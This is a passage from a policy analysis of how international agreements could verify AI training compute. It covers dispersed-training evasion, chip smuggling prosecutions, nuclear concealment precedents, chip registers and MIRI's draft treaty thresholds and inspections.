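Campus inspections raise p, which makes dispersal relatively more attractive. But some who would have cheated on an unwatched campus will find dispersal too expensive and comply instead. Violators will disperse only if the forbidden run is worth more to them than the extra cost of dispersal plus q × L.

The size of the run makes a very large difference. The table compares the run of 10²⁷ operations with one that needs as much compute as Abilene. It applies the 75% efficiency penalty for dispersed training from Epoch's earlier work to both runs, which probably understates the larger run's losses because losses grow with the number of sites. Abilene's estimated cost of $31.2 billion comes to about $30,600 per H100e. The table assumes that the violator must buy every chip, since inspectors would notice if chips disappeared from a declared campus. The 2%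 chance of discovery per site and the $20 billion penalty are invented for illustration.

| | 10²⁷ operations in a year | As much compute as Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed on one campus (H100e) | 64,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Compute needed if dispersed (H100e) | 112,000 | 1,780,000 |
| Cost of the dispersed sites | $3.4 billion | $55 billion |
| Sites of 8,000 H100e | 14 | About 220 |
| Chance that inspectors find at least one | 25% | 99% |
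| Value of the run at which cheating pays | $8.4 billion | $74 billion |

Many governments and a few companies could carry out the smaller run. The larger one would take about as many chips as ChinaTalk estimated for all of China, and at least one of the violator's sites would almost certainly be discovered. The violator could use fewer, bigger sites, but those would be easier to recognize from outside. The sites' risks of discovery may also be less independent than assumed in the table. A disciplined organization could keep all its sites secret for some time, and one defector from its headquarters could expose them all at once.

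Dispersing compute would also delay a violator, though less than it once did. Caixin Global reports that data centers take 12 to 24 months to build in the United States and 6 to 12 in China, and that a prefabricated AI data center in Ulanqab can take as little as 100 days. If dispersal delayed a violator by six months, frontier training runs would become about 2.2 times larger in that time at their recent rate of growth. This would matter a lot to a developer trying to stay ahead, but hardly at all to one that can wait for a particular dangerous capability.

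The risk that insiders will reveal a secret site is harder to include in the calculation. Anyone who installs its racks or maintains its cooling could inform the other side, whereas the owner of a lawful campus doesn't need its builders to keep quiet. A closed military program could probably manage this risk better than a company whose engineers can resign and join a competitor.

### Where the threshold lies

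Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled this kind of evasion and found it affordable at low thresholds but steeply more expensive near the frontier. Dispersal is therefore a much smaller threat to an agreement meant only to stop training far beyond today's largest models than to one meant to stop runs that a mid-sized company could afford.

A low threshold also covers more of the sites that a violator might use. If the threshold were thousands of chips, finding an undeclared site with 8,000 H100e would be enough to prove a violation. Inspectors would have to show that the same site was working with others if the threshold were hundreds of thousands, because the site would be legal on its own. However, a low threshold leaves inspectors with far more lawful sites to check.

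Some displacement could happen without anyone breaking the rules. If inspections began at 100 megawatts, a company that wanted to protect its research could build several 90-megawatt sites and have nothing to declare. It would lose some efficiency and pay for extra network links, but it would avoid foreign inspectors. An agreement could prevent much of this by counting each owner's chips across all its sites. The displacement would be hard to measure because developers already spread their compute across sites for other reasons.

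*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic, warning that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It also cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over distributed computing in general. The argument is a good objection to rules that depend on finding big buildings, but it is less convincing as a claim about frontier training today, which still needs enormous numbers of specialized chips from a few manufacturers. It would become stronger if developers learned to produce dangerous capabilities with much less compute, because the threshold would then have to fall to a level where dispersing the compute is easy.

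### What chip smuggling shows

No agreement on AI compute exists, so there is no direct evidence of how much computing work one would push outside the large campuses. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the closest comparison. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server manufacturer Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023.

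One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Fortune (2026) reported in March that prosecutors had not accused the company itself of wrongdoing.

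The smuggled quantities are large even by the standards of a campus. Epoch's cost model puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $22,000 per H100e at Colossus 2's efficiency. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy around 110,000 H100e, nearly as much as the dispersed version of the smaller run needs. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that about $510 million of servers, or roughly 23,000 H100e, went to China in three weeks of 2025. The true numbers may be lower, since smugglers' customers usually pay more.

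Other prosecutions suggest that the case was not unique. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* covers five cases in all.

Nobody knows the total precisely. ChinaTalk estimated that smugglers had brought about 452,000 H100 equivalents into China, with a 90% range from 193,500 to 1.345 million. It raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Super Micro case. If one prosecution can change a national estimate by 30%, inspectors could not use such an estimate to show that a declaration was complete.

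These cases are good evidence that tens of thousands of chips can cross borders without the exporting government's knowledge, but weaker evidence of where the chips end up. The closest thing to a list of destinations comes from Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg found that Chinese companies were planning 39 data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, with more than 115,000 chips that US rules kept from them. The plans don't prove that the chips arrived.

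Local authorities had approved these data centers, so the buildings were not secret even if the source of the chips was. Chinese companies did not have to hide their data centers from their own government, and US export law gave American inspectors no right to enter them. A state that broke a promise to declare its chips would also have to hide the buildings or disguise what was in them. Smuggling therefore shows how a violator might acquire undeclared chips, but not whether it could run them undetected for months.

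The export controls seem to have displaced some compute, and much of it moved lawfully. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use roughly one million H100e abroad, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. The companies rent many of these in large commercial data centers, some built for a single Chinese customer. When a restriction leaves a legal way around it, buyers have less need for secret sites. The comparison with a treaty is imperfect because the export controls restrict buying chips, while campus inspections would restrict what owners do with chips they already have.

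### Undeclared nuclear plants

Several states have built secret nuclear plants while inspectors were visiting declared ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected research reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex near Baghdad. After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not been able to enter because Iraq had not declared them. Inspectors who could enter only the declared halls of an AI campus could similarly miss computing elsewhere on the site.

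Iran's Fordow plant fits the displacement argument more closely. The IAEA had been inspecting Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz since 2003. In September 2009, Iran told the agency about a second plant, under a mountain near Qom, shortly before the United States, Britain and France publicly disclosed it. Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow and about 50,000 at Natanz. A plant of Fordow's size is too small to fuel a power station but could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about a year.

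Iran said it built Fordow to protect its nuclear program from military attack, so inspections at Natanz may not have been the main reason for it. Foreign intelligence services, rather than the inspectors at Natanz, found Fordow before it had enriched any uranium, so a secret site can fail even if inspections of declared sites play no part in exposing it.

North Korea built a centrifuge hall inside an existing building at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear complex, rather than at another site. Outsiders had not recognized the conversion from satellite images. In 2010 North Korea showed the hall, which held about 2,000 centrifuges, to visiting American scientists. It had expelled the IAEA's inspectors the year before, so the case is weak evidence of what regular visits would have caught.

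These cases also include only the secret plants that somebody found or that a government chose to reveal, so they can't show how often concealment succeeds. The physical comparison with AI depends on the size of the run. A few thousand centrifuges need little electricity and give off little heat, much like a cluster of a few hundred chips. A run on the scale of Abilene needs hundreds of megawatts for weeks or months, and no secret enrichment plant like Fordow had to hide that much power use.

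## Accounting for chips that are not on a declared campus

Inspectors could have an exact count for every declared campus and still not know how many chips are elsewhere. The obvious way to find out is subtraction:

unaccounted for = chips made − chips on declared sites − chips in transit − chips retired

This accounting applies the nuclear material balance to chips worldwide instead of to material at one plant. Campus declarations supply only one term in the balance. The others have to come from the companies that make, ship, sell and scrap chips, and public estimates of those terms are rough.

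### The balance at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. It is less sure how many were running, because new chips spend weeks or months with server assemblers and installers. If that takes one quarter, the chips running in December were those sold by September, or by June if it takes two.

| End of 2025, H100e | One-quarter lag | Two-quarter lag |
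|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | 20 million |
| In transit or being installed | 4 million | 8 million |
| Running | 16 million | 12 million |

Suppose inspectors had found 12 million H100e running on declared sites, and the owners had said the other 8 million were still on their way. Public information could not have disproved this. But if the true lag was one quarter, 4 million H100e would have been running at undeclared sites. That is more than twice the 1.7 million that OpenAI used at the time, and enough for about 60 training runs of 10²⁷ operations each in a year.

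The lag also changes. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said weeks. Sales records don't reliably show when chips reach the company that will run them, because Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer. Epoch AI points out that this customer may be a server assembler that will never run the chips.

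The other terms are uncertain too. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals span about a factor of two. The interval for the world total is probably narrower because some errors cancel out, but even a 5% error would be a million H100e. The database also leaves out the smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

Retirements can be left out of an estimate of the world's chip stock with little error because the industry is growing so fast, but inspectors enforcing an agreement would have to check every claim that a chip was gone. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 6.7 million of the 20 million H100e were at least a year old. If owners reported a tenth of those as scrapped, inspectors would have to trace 670,000 H100e through disposal records.

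The gap widens as chip sales grow. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, quarterly sales would have risen from about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 10 million a year later, and a one-quarter uncertainty about when chips were installed would then cover 10 million H100e. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs alone exceeded all the computing power OpenAI had been using nine months earlier, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

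### From owners to locations

It is easier to find out who bought the chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch's ownership data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. (They call these chips, but the total matches Epoch's figure in H100 equivalents.) Another 1.12 million went to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million with no known owner. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

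A million H100e is as much compute as the whole Abilene campus has, so the limit isn't very reassuring. The limit also holds only if nobody is hiding chips they are known to own. Microsoft's purchases may be well documented, but a purchase record doesn't show which building a chip went to or whether it is still there.

Most of the unnamed owners are probably ordinary businesses. Epoch AI thinks the largest group is the dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. Others include national laboratories, companies that run their own models, and projects backed by governments outside the United States to build domestic AI industries. These government-backed projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. A government could simply ask most of these owners where their chips are.

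Campus declarations shrink this search because inspectors no longer have to look elsewhere for the chips they find at Abilene. But they need the makers' and sellers' records to check those chips against. Without these records, inspectors who count 400,000 chips at Abilene can't tell whether another 40,000 went somewhere else.

### A register from factory to scrap

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested an early version of such a list, in which each advanced chip would get a physical identifier during production and producers, sellers and resellers would have to report every transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggested also recording each chip's declared use and having certified outside auditors visit large data centers.

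The register could also show who is responsible for a missing chip. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), it is the last recorded holder, which gives every company in the chain a reason to check its customers. Random audits of the register would probably be enough, because anyone assembling a cluster for frontier training would have to divert many chips.

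A register like this would show which chips were in transit to a data center and who held each one, so inspectors could ask the holder to produce it. It would have listed the chips that make up the 4 million H100e in doubt at the end of 2025 by serial number and by the assembler or warehouse holding them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a register feasible in the near term because few factories can make such chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make chips of roughly the right generations. Even fewer companies can supply the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. They point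 out that if every new chip enters the register, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins.

Finding the chips already sold is the hard part. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, a register of new chips alone would cover two-thirds of the total after one year and almost 90% after two. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. This is right for a limit on training. If governments located 99% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the missing 200,000 would still be enough for three training runs a year of 10²⁷ operations each. The problem fades with time because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years.

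### The 16-chip threshold

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their draft treaty is a useful test case because it is meant to account for all AI chips, including those outside declared campuses. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, only about twice what Covenant-72B needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval.

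Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The number comes from the training limits. At half of their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s reach the lower limit in:

10²² ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The upper limit is a hundred times higher, so an unregistered group would need two years to reach it. Such a group could therefore do small training runs quickly, but a banned run would be impractical.

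By the same reasoning, an agreement that banned only runs above 10²⁷ operations could leave clusters of up to 16,000 H100e unregistered, provided each cluster worked alone. A threshold as low as 16 chips is needed only when the limit on training is very strict. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would require licenses starting at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 50 and 500 H100e at 8-bit precision.

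MIRI amended the definition in April 2026 because clusters can work together. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the treaty already banned training across many small groups of chips, but the original wording made violations too hard to prove. Each group could be exempt on its own, so its owner could deny wrongdoing if inspectors found it. The treaty now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI expects this to make an illegal network much more expensive and easier to detect.

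The amendment also requires more lawful owners to register. For example, a university laboratory might have two standard servers of eight chips each. If the chips are H100s, the laboratory is exactly at both limits and has nothing to register. If they are H200s, which are just as fast but have 141 gigabytes of memory each, the laboratory has 2,256 gigabytes in total and must register.

Even this threshold might not stay low enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. To keep the same control over capability, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years, and it would soon cover home computers. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues call this ban unfortunate but necessary.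 Governments would probably be less willing to accept it than the chip register.

### Moving the chips

Scher and colleagues would give each government 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list every chip's location, type, serial number and connections, and would be updated at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

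Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners, if inspectors could monitor them there. Smaller clusters would have to move, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The coalition's technical body, which would coordinate the monitoring, could order a country to consolidate further if its chips were still in too many places to monitor.

An appendix to the draft sets out a timetable for finding the clusters, starting with the largest. Its logic becomes clear when the deadlines are compared with the time a cluster of each size would need for a banned run:

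| Cluster size | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |

Authorities would reach clusters of each size at about the time a single one could have finished a banned run by itself. This sets priorities neatly, but it doesn't account for clusters working together. The last row also conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text, so the drafters seem to expect governments to miss the smallest clusters at first.

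The first deadline is realistic only if governments have prepared, because nobody can find every large data center in a day. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to already know about most of them. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Satellites would no longer help at that size, so authorities would rely on sales records, interviews, compulsory reporting and offers to buy the chips.

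Most AI chips are already in relatively few facilities, so authorities could secure the bulk of them quickly, even if securing the small clusters took years.

### Challenge inspections and whistleblowers

A register covers only the chips that someone has reported or traced. For the rest, the MIRI draft relies on challenge inspections, in which one country asks to visit a suspected site in another. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, foreign officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles, which matters most for small clusters because a truck could carry one away.

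Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If a country had 1,000 plausible buildings and inspectors chose at random, they would have a 2% chance each year of visiting the right one. They would need good intelligence to choose better, and campus declarations would help only by removing known sites from the list.

The bigger weakness is that an executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty's council can stop a challenge inspection only with a three-quarters majority. A refusal would make the other side suspicious but wouldn't establish what was in the building. Chinese and American negotiators would probably each want a veto for their own country and object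 to the other having one.

Whistleblowers would not need the council's permission to report a violation. The draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families from retaliation, cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting, and offer them asylum. The asylum offer has precedents, including a 1992 American law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Nuclear safeguards have no comparable protection for informants, according to Scher and colleagues.

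Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year and that they all decide independently. With n people, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives a 63% chance for a site that 100 people know about, but 5% for one known to five. A government would choose loyal staff and threaten them, so the true chances could be much lower. MIRI is more optimistic about detecting large networks of small sites, because technicians would have to set up and maintain every site. A single small cluster, which two or three people can run, is the hardest to detect, both through informants and by satellite.

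### What a low threshold would cost

Nobody has published a count of the clusters above 16 H100e. As a rough example, suppose 1% of the roughly 34 million H100e now running were in clusters that averaged 50 H100e. That would be 340,000 H100e in 6,800 clusters. Authorities would have to deal with thousands of universities, hospitals and small companies to cover that 1%, while the 99 large sites that Epoch tracks hold almost half of the world's AI compute.

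Governments could afford to buy the chips and house them in monitored data centers. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 340,000 H100e would cost around $10.6 billion. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, they would need about 340 megawatts of data center capacity. The greater burden would be on the owners, some of whom have good reasons to keep their machines nearby, such as a hospital that doesn't want patient records to leave the building.

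Under the draft, governments should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. A company with three racks of AI chips in a large ordinary data center would have to move them or accept inspectors in a building used mostly for other work. Scher and colleagues concede that separating the equipment could be more trouble than monitoring it where it is.

They also replace some physical access at sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence data centers, with more automated monitoring. Governments would be unlikely to sign without this exception, but one that wanted to hide a forbidden project would probably put it in one of those facilities.

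The draft also depends on governments being able to find chips within their own borders. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If those shares also apply to the chips now running, about 6 million H100e are in other countries. Not all of these countries have capable customs services and company registers. A country that hosts data centers for foreign firms may have few officials who could recognize an AI chip, let alone audit thousands of them. The chips already there, including smuggled ones, may also have passed through several resellers that kept poor records.

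### Whether small data centers can be exempt

An agreement could avoid most of these burdens by exempting small data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this may not be possible. Large companies would train in a few big data centers if unrestricted, but a state breaking an agreement might combine many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers. A register can show that chips are missing even if nobody knows where they are.

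Harack and colleagues at Oxford are more hopeful about verifying data centers. They propose putting special hardware at each site, which favors large sites because one installation there covers many more chips. They intend the system to cover small sites too. But their optimism is about checking what known chips are doing, so it doesn't contradict the warning about small sites.

The two positions lead to a similar practical problem. If small sites can't be exempt and every site needs equipment and inspectors, the cost of verification depends largely on the number of sites. The roughly 18 million H100e outside the sites Epoch tracks would fill 1,800 data centers of 10,000 H100e each, 180 of 100,000, or about 12 the size of Colossus 2. An agreement that lets owners choose among these arrangements has to budget for verifying 1,800 sites.

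### Concentration by treaty

Developers have built large campuses for power, fast connections and room to grow, and they could change course if linked smaller sites became cheaper. Compulsory consolidation under the MIRI draft would remove that choice, because chips would have to be in monitored facilities even if other sites were cheaper. The agreement would then create and enforce concentration, and the existing campuses would only mean that some of it had already happened.

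Scher and colleagues see consolidation as a substitute for chips that can reliably report their own location and use, which don't exist yet. Owners could leave such chips where they are. They think the technology needs two to five more years of development, plus time to manufacture new chips or modify old ones. Consolidation might therefore be temporary, though governments that had just moved thousands of clusters would be slow to move them back.

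A monitored site full of relocated clusters would have one perimeter and one register, so its chips would be as easy to count as Abilene's. Unlike today's dedicated campuses, though, the site would hold chips belonging to hundreds of owners, all working remotely on different things. Inspectors trying to tell permitted work from forbidden work would face much the same difficulties as in a shared cloud region.

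If a country broke the rules, inspectors could shut down a few large sites faster than thousands of small ones. But consolidation also makes it easier for a government to seize the chips. If it left the agreement, the chips would already be assembled, powered and connected on its territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips shortens the time a defector would need. They considered destroying them, which would force a defector to make new ones first, but decided that monitored chips were too useful to give up.
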